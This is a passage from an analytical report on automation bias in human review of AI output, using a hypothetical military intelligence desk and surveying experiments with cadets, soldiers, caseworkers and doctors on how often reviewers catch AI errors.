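Reviewers may catch a smaller share of a model's errors as it becomes more accurate, because errors are rarer and reviewers have good reason to trust it. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people caught more of a system's failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. In a simulation of industrial process control, participants used a diagnostic aid that was right for several trials and then failed without warning. Their accuracy fell much more when the aid gave a wrong answer than when it gave none.

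In the best-known experiment on this accuracy paradox, reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge whether the candidates were good enough at mathematics for an interview. Some had an AI tool that was right about 85 per cent of the time, others had one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, and all knew their tool's accuracy. Recruiters with the more accurate tool spent less time on each application and made slightly worse decisions.

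The weaker tool's advantage in accuracy was small. According to *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), recruiters were right 72.3 per cent of the time without AI, 75.4 per cent with the weaker tool and 74.4 per cent with the stronger one. The two AI groups differed significantly only on a score that also took the recruiters' confidence into account. Collins doubts that this result would replicate but is more optimistic about the finding on time and effort. The stronger tool would have scored 85 per cent by itself, so the recruiters using it lowered accuracy by overruling it too often. The recruiters could not look up the right answer, but an analyst can check the field report, so an analyst's extra effort is more likely to improve accuracy.

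A more reliable model can make reviewers less likely to catch its errors, but it does not always do so. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that people rejected wrong advice as often from a highly reliable system as from a less reliable one.

Fewer errors may pass review even if the detection rate falls. At a constant volume, the number that pass drops whenever e × (1 − d) gets smaller, where e is the error rate and d is the detection rate. If a new model cuts the desk's error rate from 3 to 1.5 per cent, only six wrong summaries reach the reviewers, so fewer than the present 7.7 pass even if the reviewers approve everything unread. If the model cuts the error rate only to 2.5 per cent, ten wrong summaries reach the reviewers, and more pass than at present if the detection rate drops from 36 per cent to below 23.

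When reviewers catch more errors to begin with, a smaller drop in their catch rate is enough to cancel out the benefit of a lower error rate. Reviewers who caught 80 per cent of the original 12 errors would let 2.4 through. After the error rate halved, they would have to catch at least 60 per cent to let no more than that through.

In Lijo's model, careful reviewers may check less as a language model improves, and so cancel the whole gain in accuracy. In an example where finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing the damage from a missed one takes ten hours, the best policy lets errors through in about 0.85 per cent of drafts. Until the language model's error rate falls below that share, the share stays the same and improving the language model only saves time.

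Over-trust does more harm. By the same calculation, a reviewer who believed that a model with a 3 per cent error rate had a rate of only 0.3 per cent would stop checking altogether. Lijo tested over-trust on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief. When told that the drafting model erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Nobody seems to have run the same test on people.

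Experience may not correct such a mistake. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. A reviewer who stops opening the field reports no longer finds out how often the summaries are wrong.

Finally, a better model usually attracts more work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency whose applications triple while its error rate halves, so harmful approvals rise by half. At the desk, if there were 1,200 summaries with an error rate of 1.5 per cent, 18 errors would reach the reviewers. The same two reviewers would catch about a quarter of them, and 13.4 would pass. This is a realistic worry for a platform growing as fast as Maven.

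### Tempo, blame and the approve button

A supervisor who sees only the finished summaries can hardly tell a careful reviewer from an idle one. If 3 per cent of summaries contain errors, a reviewer who approves everything is right 97 per cent of the time, and one who catches 60 per cent of the errors reaches 98.8 per cent. Yin and colleagues prove that a version of this problem arises in paid work. If pay rises linearly with the accuracy of the final output, the pay needed to keep a reviewer working grows at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the minimum pay. Soldiers aren't paid this way, but a performance report based on accuracy would have the same weakness.

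Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told CNN that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders and their staffs must work through decisions (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). A unit that counts the minutes between report and target nomination will easily see when a reviewer adds six. Press reports from Gaza describe approvals within seconds. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

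The design of the review screen can add to the pressure. Suppose that approving a summary takes one click and rejecting it requires a six-minute form. If the desk's reviewers wrongly reject 10 per cent of the correct summaries they check, the false-alarm rate in *EduPanel*, they will reject about 18 of the 160, including the three or so that are wrong. The forms would take nearly two of their 16 hours, so 18 other summaries would go unchecked. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a finding that automation bias is particularly pronounced where an interface encourages people to accept by default, without giving a reason.

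Rank and blame probably weaken review too. If a sergeant holds back a summary that a colonel is waiting for, everyone sees the delay that day. If the sergeant lets an error through, it may come to light weeks later or never, and several other people will have approved something based on it. Heng, who writes about AI in decisions to use force, argues that governments need people whose job is to challenge assumptions and groupthink. A reviewer at a brigade desk needs similar protection, because every justified rejection denies somebody a product they want.

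Time pressure, volume and rare errors weaken review even when the reviewer is not biased. Someone who trusted the model exactly as much as its accuracy justified, but had one shift to review 400 summaries, would still approve most of them without opening the field reports. A commander could test whether a reviewer misses errors because of the procedure or because of automation bias by giving that reviewer ten summaries, the ten field reports and an hour. If the reviewer now finds the errors, the procedure was the cause. If the reviewer reads the reports and still approves the wrong summaries, automation bias is the more likely cause.

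Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, similarly distinguish between the user, the technical design and the organisation. They cite the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran its branches. Users accepted the system's errors despite substantial contrary evidence, but a researcher they quote blames a "gross failure of management". *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) likewise attributes much over-reliance to incentives built into a system, which give people little reason to put effort into checking. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would do little to fix problems caused by a quota or a form.

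Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that armed forces have unusual control over their users' training, doctrine and procedures. This gives them more power than most employers over the conditions that weaken review, but it also lets a commander set a tempo that no reviewer can meet.

### Losing the skill to check

An analyst must know what a good summary of hearsay looks like to notice when a summary has turned hearsay into fact. Analysts learn this largely by writing summaries, which the model now does for them. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that use AI, describes senior staff who catch the model's errors at first, but whose detection rate "declines silently" over months of reduced practice.

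*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases, h, that people must work themselves to keep their skill constant:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is the speed at which people learn from its failures, and γ is the speed at which their skill fades. Suppose φ is ten times γ, which is another invented figure. If the AI failed in 3 per cent of cases, analysts would have to do 77 per cent of the cases themselves. If it failed in 1.5 per cent, they would have to do 87 per cent, because they would have fewer failures to learn from.

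Commanders are unlikely to adopt a summarising tool if analysts must still write three-quarters of the summaries by hand, so if the formula is roughly right, some loss of skill is very likely. The loss may take years to show at a desk whose senior analysts learned the job before the model was introduced, but their replacements will have to judge summaries without having written many.

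## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and officers

An analyst with 108 seconds per summary would miss many errors even if they trusted the model exactly as much as it deserved. Many legal and ethical scholars assume that soldiers also trust machines too much. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that few of these scholars have tested the assumption, and that they have repeated it so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom. A handful of experiments now provide some evidence. They used aircraft pictures, video clips and strike recommendations rather than summaries of field reports, so their results apply only partly to the brigade desk.

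### A baseline from nine countries

The largest of these experiments tested members of the public rather than soldiers. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022 to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. The samples represented the adult population in seven countries, including the United States, but only city dwellers in China and Russia.

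Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then judged ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some of the features obscured. In the five harder pictures, one feature could be completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

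After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct. In a ninth condition, participants received no recommendation. If participants answered correctly but switched after a wrong recommendation, the researchers could directly observe an error of commission.

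Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject the algorithm's advice. Over-reliance appeared among people with a little more experience and levelled off among those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know. The difficulty of the picture, a person's general trust in AI and the description of the adviser also made a difference.

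If the curve holds for staff work, an analyst who has used a model for a few months may be a riskier reviewer than a newcomer who distrusts it. But the experiment compared different people at one time and did not follow the same people as they learned. Experience and familiarity with AI also made up four-fifths of the index of AI background, and a two-question quiz made up the rest. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions correctly, so the top of the curve describes people with a lot of exposure to AI, few of whom showed that they understood it.

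### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the 2022 experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Either result was plausible. Future officers might rely on machines because they expect to fight at high speed and lack the technical knowledge to see the risks. They might also be more careful, because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and they may one day have to depend on it in combat.

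The main results come from the easier pictures, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. By the researchers' count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent.

The cadets also changed their answer more often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it had not (4.6 per cent), but hardly distinguished between an algorithm (6.5 per cent) and a human (6.1 per cent). Neither the testing nor the type of adviser measurably affected the young members of the public. The switching rates in the paper's summary statistics are about twice as high for both groups, so the differences between conditions are more reliable than the rates themselves.

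Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, meaning trust that matches a system's real accuracy. Trusting a well-tested tool more is generally sensible, since it usually is more reliable. In this experiment, though, the description of the adviser's testing was uninformative, because the advice was correct or incorrect at random. An analyst who knows that a summarising tool has passed its benchmark could similarly be swayed by a summary it gets wrong.

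### What the cadet percentages count

The same paper gives a second pair of figures for following wrong advice, 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These are about twice as high as the first pair, mainly because the denominator is different.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switches to a wrong AI answer | 20 | 143 |
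| Switches as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switches as a share of wrong-advice trials, if half the advice was wrong | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Estimate from the regression model | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The lower figures are the errors divided by all easier trials with AI advice, including those with correct advice, where nobody could have followed a wrong answer. Chance decided whether the advice was right, so about half of it should have been wrong, and counting only the trials with wrong advice would roughly double the rate. The statistical model used only those trials, 870 across both groups. Adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and participants' knowledge of AI and attitudes to it seems to have changed little.

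Cadets followed the machine in 8.3 per cent of the cases where it was wrong (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1 per cent). The interval is wide because they made only 20 such errors.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. The 516 trials are about the number expected if they included every easier picture with AI advice, even when the advice matched the cadet's first answer. In that case, a cadet who correctly identified a friendly aircraft, received matching advice and kept the answer would be counted as showing algorithm aversion.

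In most of the trials where cadets were counted as rejecting correct advice, their first answer was probably already right. About 258 of the cadets' trials would have had correct advice, and they "rejected" it in 229. During practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. At that rate, they would have started with the right answer in about 200 of the 258 trials and had no reason to switch. The time limit probably made them less accurate than during practice, but hardly enough to make all 229 trials real refusals. The paper's finding that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice depends on this count, so it is weak evidence that aversion is the stronger tendency. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

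The same problem makes over-reliance look rarer than it was. When a participant's first answer was wrong and the algorithm made the same mistake, keeping that answer did not count as automation bias, even though the advice supported it. This must have happened often in the public sample, whose practice score of 52 per cent was barely better than guessing between two options.

### How far the cadet result reaches

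Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training explains the cadets' better performance, but concede that they cannot prove it. Their model gives this explanation little support. The cadets scored much higher on the index of AI background (0.41 against 0.25), but the index did not predict who followed wrong advice once the model controlled for which group a person was in. Something else about the cadets may have mattered, such as how the academy selects them, how seriously they took a military task or how good they were at it. The model adjusts for practice scores, but a score from five pictures is a rough measure of skill.

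The two groups also differed in ways that the model did not account for. The cadets attend an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 45 per cent took part in return for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the course. Cadets who volunteer for a study on judgment may be more careful than those who don't.

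Horowitz is cautious about extending the result to serving soldiers. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), he says the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The paper calls for similar tests on non-commissioned officers and on mid- and late-career officers, who make up much of a real headquarters staff.

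The aircraft task also differs from reviewing a summary. The picture contained everything a cadet needed, but an analyst checking the summary of report 217 has to open another document. Cadets also gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, so they had a view to defend. The analyst at the brigade desk reads the summary first ("Marek's company has moved into the mill") and may never form an independent view of what the patrol reported.

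The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which a reviewer overlooks something because the machine did not mention it. When there was no recommendation, participants moved on to the next picture after their first answer, so they had no chance to make such an error. The cadets' low rate of following wrong advice therefore does not measure how many reviewers would find the families in the cellar.

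### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting screen

An Israeli study by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, used a task much closer to real targeting. Before they had any data, the researchers outlined two possible results. Decision-makers might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because they worry about AI's limits and about who is accountable for its mistakes.

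*Black Box Warfare* (2026) appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, the researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on intelligence from either the system or human intelligence officers.

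Participants were less willing to approve a strike when a machine recommended it than when an officer did, especially when high collateral damage was likely. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias and describe the result as strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky adds that this is one study with clear limitations and urges caution about its findings.

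This experiment had 2,015 participants from a military that uses such systems in war, and it is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence about how well they review the machine's output. A lower approval rate for the machine than for a human shows which source they prefer, but they could still be approving too many strikes from both.

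Suppose officers see 100 proposed strikes, 20 of which rest on bad intelligence. They approve 90 when an analyst proposes them and 80 when a machine does. By the study's measure, they are averse to the machine. But if they choose which 20 machine proposals to reject more or less at random, they stop only 4 of the 20 bad ones, and the other 16 go ahead. Their override rate and detection rate are both 20 per cent.

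If the machine explains its recommendations, approvals might rise to 90 and close the gap. The officers may have used the explanations to recognise all 80 sound proposals and half of the 20 bad ones, which would raise their detection rate to 50 per cent. Or they may just have become more comfortable with the machine and rejected 10 proposals at random, which would stop only 2 bad ones on average. Approvals are the same in both cases, so a closed gap would not by itself show that explanations led to the "more thoughtful evaluations" the abstract credits them with.

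It may also be unfair to call some of this reluctance "aversion". A commander can ask an intelligence officer where a report came from and how sure the source was, but cannot get those answers from a system that shows only a recommendation. It is reasonable to demand more evidence before a strike that could kill civilians, and doing so is a bias only if the system was as reliable as the officer.

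### Australian trainees and labelled video

An Australian experiment found no over-reliance on AI decision support and no benefit from it. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee acted as the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting a patrol and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. For each clip, they either clicked the mouse to shoot or let it run to its end. Their orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

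In one series of clips, a stranger dressed as a soldier or a civilian came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had correct on-screen labels, some had wrong ones, and some had none. The labels were like those of Athena AI, a commercial product that draws a box around an object and names it.

The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw themselves. The researchers had also warned them that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

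Trainees in the second series were nearly always right, so they may not have needed help, but the first series was harder. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, they imply that in the sharper version of the cabin clips trainees chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle and only about 29 per cent when the stranger held a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, but the trainees disregarded the labels.

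The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. For the sharper cabin clips, the estimated effect of a correct label was zero, but if trainees were otherwise right half the time, the margin of error would allow a shift of about ten percentage points either way. The margins for the other clips were wider.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the same project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the conclusion to fairly straightforward situations, in which operators feel confident in what they see for themselves. The nearest equivalent in Maven is the yellow box around a possible target. An analyst who sees only a summary cannot check it against their own view of the patrol's encounter, and may depend on the machine much more than the trainees did.

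### Officers' attitudes and Air Force planning trials

Paul Lushenko surveyed US officers for *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) using a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a system to see which ones affect people's judgment of it. Kahn and colleagues, citing this study and an earlier one of cadets' attitudes, write that the military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

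The West Point cadets had similarly mixed views. They were more likely than the public to see many beneficial uses for AI, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans, whereas the public clearly tended to agree. These attitudes are encouraging, but a survey can only show how much checking officers think they should do and doesn't measure how much they actually do.

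The US Air Force has run trials of software that generates courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. These trials mainly measure how quickly people and machines produce plans and whether the plans would work. They don't show whether an officer would notice the flaw in a bad plan. To measure that, the Air Force would have to give officers plans with known flaws and count how many they reject.

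### Whether soldiers trust machines too much or too little

Researchers disagree about whether people are more inclined to over-rely on machines or to distrust them. Shereshevsky argues that those who fear automation bias overlook research showing that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high, as they are in targeting. Most of the military evidence supports his view or shows no effect.

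| Study | Participants | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets | Aircraft pictures with right or wrong advice | Less over-reliance than the public; the measure of aversion is unclear |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | Strike recommendations from a machine or an officer | Fewer approvals for the machine, until it gave more detail |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainees | Video with right, wrong or no labels | No measurable effect of the labels |

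The results conflict less than the competing terms suggest. The cadets sometimes followed wrong advice, so automation bias exists in at least one military group, though at a lower rate than among young civilians. The Israeli personnel preferred an officer's advice to a machine's, but the cadets switched their answers about equally often for either. The Australian trainees ignored labels that could have helped them. Soldiers probably have no fixed tendency to trust or distrust machines, and how much they rely on one seems to depend on whether they can check the answer themselves, what they know about the system and how serious a mistake would be.

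Together, the experiments are evidence against the fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends because they trust it. They provide less evidence about whether people will approve outputs unread because there are too many of them.

Commanders who distrust a machine may still approve more strikes if it proposes many more targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If commanders approved all 100 of the first and only a tenth of the second, they would still approve 1,825 of the machine's targets, more than eighteen times as many. His argument is theoretical and concerns lawful targets, but it applies equally to errors. A sceptical commander who rejects most of the machine's proposals could approve more wrong ones in total than a trusting commander did under the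 slower process.

### Fatigue, repetition and real tempo

Critics of these studies could object that a survey lacks the conditions under which review breaks down. The median cadet judged ten pictures and finished in 12 minutes. The Australian trainees watched about four minutes of video. The 7- and 10-second limits put the cadets under some time pressure, but not for a whole shift, and no further work accumulated while they thought.

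The share of wrong advice was also unrealistically high, at about half of the recommendations the cadets received, compared with 3 per cent of the summaries at the invented desk. Since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, the cadets' 8.3 per cent is more likely to understate than overstate how often people follow a wrong output in daily work.

Artificial stakes could distort the results in either direction. Participants may approve an imaginary strike more readily than a real one because nobody will die. They may also reject one more readily because no colonel is waiting for the target and no unit is under fire from the building. Participants who know that researchers are studying their judgment may also want to appear careful, particularly in Israel, where press reports have accused soldiers of approving an AI system's targets within seconds.

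Kahn and colleagues also suggest experiments with whole teams, to study a possible source of error that tests of individuals cannot capture. If a unit's standing procedures require people to trust the algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation, however well calibrated each person is. Dobos and colleagues call for more complex and stressful simulations, in which the right decision is less obvious.

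A brigade could run such an experiment during an exercise. If its analysts reviewed 400 summaries a day for a week, with a known error in 12 of each day's summaries, they would face 84 errors under fairly realistic conditions. A detection rate of 36 per cent would then have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish weak review from good review. The errors could include omitted facts, which none of the military experiments so far has tested.

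## Experiments with people checking text written by language models

Some civilian experiments resemble the work of reviewing a summary more closely than the military ones do. Most are from medicine, where researchers have given doctors advice from a language model and deliberately made some of it wrong. No published trial seems to have done this with lawyers or intelligence analysts.

### Wrong advice from a language model

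The most detailed of these trials, *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), tested 125 non-profit caseworkers who help poor Americans apply for food assistance. They were given 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 answered without help, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right, from 53 per cent for some participants to 100 per cent for others.

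For 35 of the questions, at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion from the chatbot. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 38 per cent of these questions correctly. Caseworkers with one answered 72.9 per cent correctly when the suggestion was correct and 18.5 per cent when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, from 75 to about 30 per cent, so many caseworkers got questions wrong that they would have got right alone.

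Caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with a chatbot and 38 without, so they do not seem to have spent extra time checking its suggestions. They also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They reported following about 70 per cent of suggestions, and Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. Being unable to tell the difference also led caseworkers to reject good advice. On hard questions, those whose chatbot was always right answered only 65 per cent correctly.

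An average can hide this kind of harm. If a share p of the suggestions is right, and people react to each suggestion as they did in the trial, their accuracy on the 35 questions is:

accuracy = 72.9p + 18.5(1 − p)

This exceeds the 38 per cent they managed alone when p is above 0.36. A chatbot that was wrong more often than right could therefore raise average accuracy, and a commander who saw only the average would conclude that the tool worked, even though accuracy halved on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

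People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. These doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others.

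If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the doctors with flawed advice were right in about 62 per cent of the altered ones. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors probably never saw the errors. The training may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The flawed advice still had a large effect, even though the doctors had more of such training than most staff officers are likely to get.

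In a third study, the model made its own mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 doctors on 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors first answered alone, then saw a model's answer with the passages it cited and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, although part of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions a second time.

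The published counts imply that the model was wrong in 92 of the 736 cases. The doctors were right in 48 of those 92 before they saw the model's answer and in 31 afterwards.

| Reviewers and task | Wrong outputs | Reviewers right when the model was wrong | Right on the same items without AI | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 caseworkers, 45 questions on benefits | 0 to 47%, depending on the group | 18.5% | 38% | Median of 37 seconds a question, against 38 without AI |
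| 44 doctors, six written cases | Half, in one of the two groups | About 62% (estimate) | Not tested | Up to 75 minutes for all six |
| 46 doctors, 16 questions on dermatology | 12.5% | 34% | 52% | An expected 20 to 30 minutes for all 16 |

These percentages are only roughly comparable to a detection rate, because a caseworker could recognise a suggestion as wrong and then pick another wrong answer. The researchers also asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas an analyst can settle most doubts about a summary by reading the field report.

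### Comparing a text with its source

People do better when their whole task is to find mistakes in a text. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists read radiology reports into which researchers had inserted up to seven errors. The radiologists did not know how many errors each report contained. In reports with five to seven errors, they logged 4.2 on average. If nearly all of these were inserted errors, the radiologists found between 60 and 84 per cent of the errors in those reports. They raised only three false alarms in 32 readings of clean reports.

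A desk probably could not do much better than this, because the radiologists were specialists, they were looking for errors, and most of the reports contained some. An analyst reading summaries that are right 97 per cent of the time has much less reason to keep looking. The researchers meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71 per cent of the invented findings as insignificant. A review step that let reviewers pass errors they considered minor would have let many of these through.

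Omissions may be harder to catch. In *CARE* (Bedi and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians read a source document and a model's summary of it, and highlighted important sentences that the summary had left out. An analyst checking the summary of report 217 for missing facts would do much the same. The clinicians independently highlighted 52.2 per cent of the sentences that a program had flagged as omissions. Some flags may have been wrong and the program may have missed other omissions, so this figure isn't a detection rate. The study also had only three clinicians, so we can't infer from it how likely a reviewer is to notice the families in the cellar.

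Careful checking can remove most errors from a draft if people have time for it. *For the record*, a review of speech software in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Speech recognition often leaves garbled words that are easy to notice, so the result may not hold for a language model's fluent sentences. The same paper reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, far longer than the 108 seconds a lone analyst has for each report.

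### Fluency, confidence and citations

Fluent prose may make people check less, but hardly anyone seems to have tested this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the idea plausible but found no study that examined it directly. A proper test would present the same error in polished and in clumsy wording and compare how many reviewers catch it in each version.

The evidence on showing reviewers a model's confidence is also thin. Gosciak and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that confidence scores can raise trust yet fail to improve accuracy when people and models make similar mistakes. If a summary omits the last line of a report and a tired analyst also misses it, a confidence score of 95 per cent will not help the analyst catch the omission.

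Few readers open the citations in chatbot answers. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and recorded how they used the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but their hover rate was only about 22 per cent and their click rate about 12 per cent. The students mostly rated their satisfaction with the answers above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, and analysts have more reason than students to care about accuracy. Still, click rates were low even though the students had been asked to judge accuracy and the sources were usually one click away.

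Citations can also raise trust in an answer they don't support. In an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025), people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to check.

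The time someone spends on an answer is a poor sign that they have checked it. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment, participants spent longer on their first answer and clicked more when it had references, but the researchers found no evidence that participants noticed when references were invalid. If logs show that an analyst spent two minutes on each summary, a supervisor cannot conclude that the analyst compared it with the report.

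The doctors in the dermatology study had to rate whether each cited passage supported the model's answer, so they had to look at the passages. Chanda and colleagues examined the 48 cases in which the doctor's initial answer was right and the model's was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no passage supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. None of those passages can have established the model's answer, since it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that some passages dealt with the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence needed.

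These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Some questions may have been confusing enough to cause both a mistaken rating and a mistaken switch. Apparent support also helped doctors who had started with a wrong answer. They adopted the model's correct answer in 76.9 per cent of cases when a passage seemed to support it, and in 34 per cent when none did.

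*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes "weak" automation bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from "strong" automation bias, in which they know of such evidence and follow the machine anyway. The students who ignored the references risked the weak form. The doctors consulted the evidence but seem to have misread it as support, so their error does not fit neatly into either form.

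An analyst could easily do the same with report 217, seeing that the summary and the cited passage cover the same subjects but overlooking that the summary dropped the words "may have". Reviewers who open the cited passage can catch such an omission, but the dermatology study gives reason to doubt that they will do so reliably.

### When a person and a model do worse than the model alone

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Their measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size.

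People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a normal distribution, someone with AI would outscore someone without it about 65 per cent of the time, but would outscore the better of the two working alone only about 40 per cent of the time. Excluding outlying experiments reduces the loss to g = −0.20, which is still statistically significant.

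The same researchers had found this pattern in 2024, in 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was stronger. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the person was stronger, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the 2024 analysis found losses in decision tasks and gains in content creation.

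The new analysis suggests that this is because the AI performed much better than people in decision tasks but about equally well in creative ones. A person who overrules a much better AI will usually make the result worse. Combinations also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

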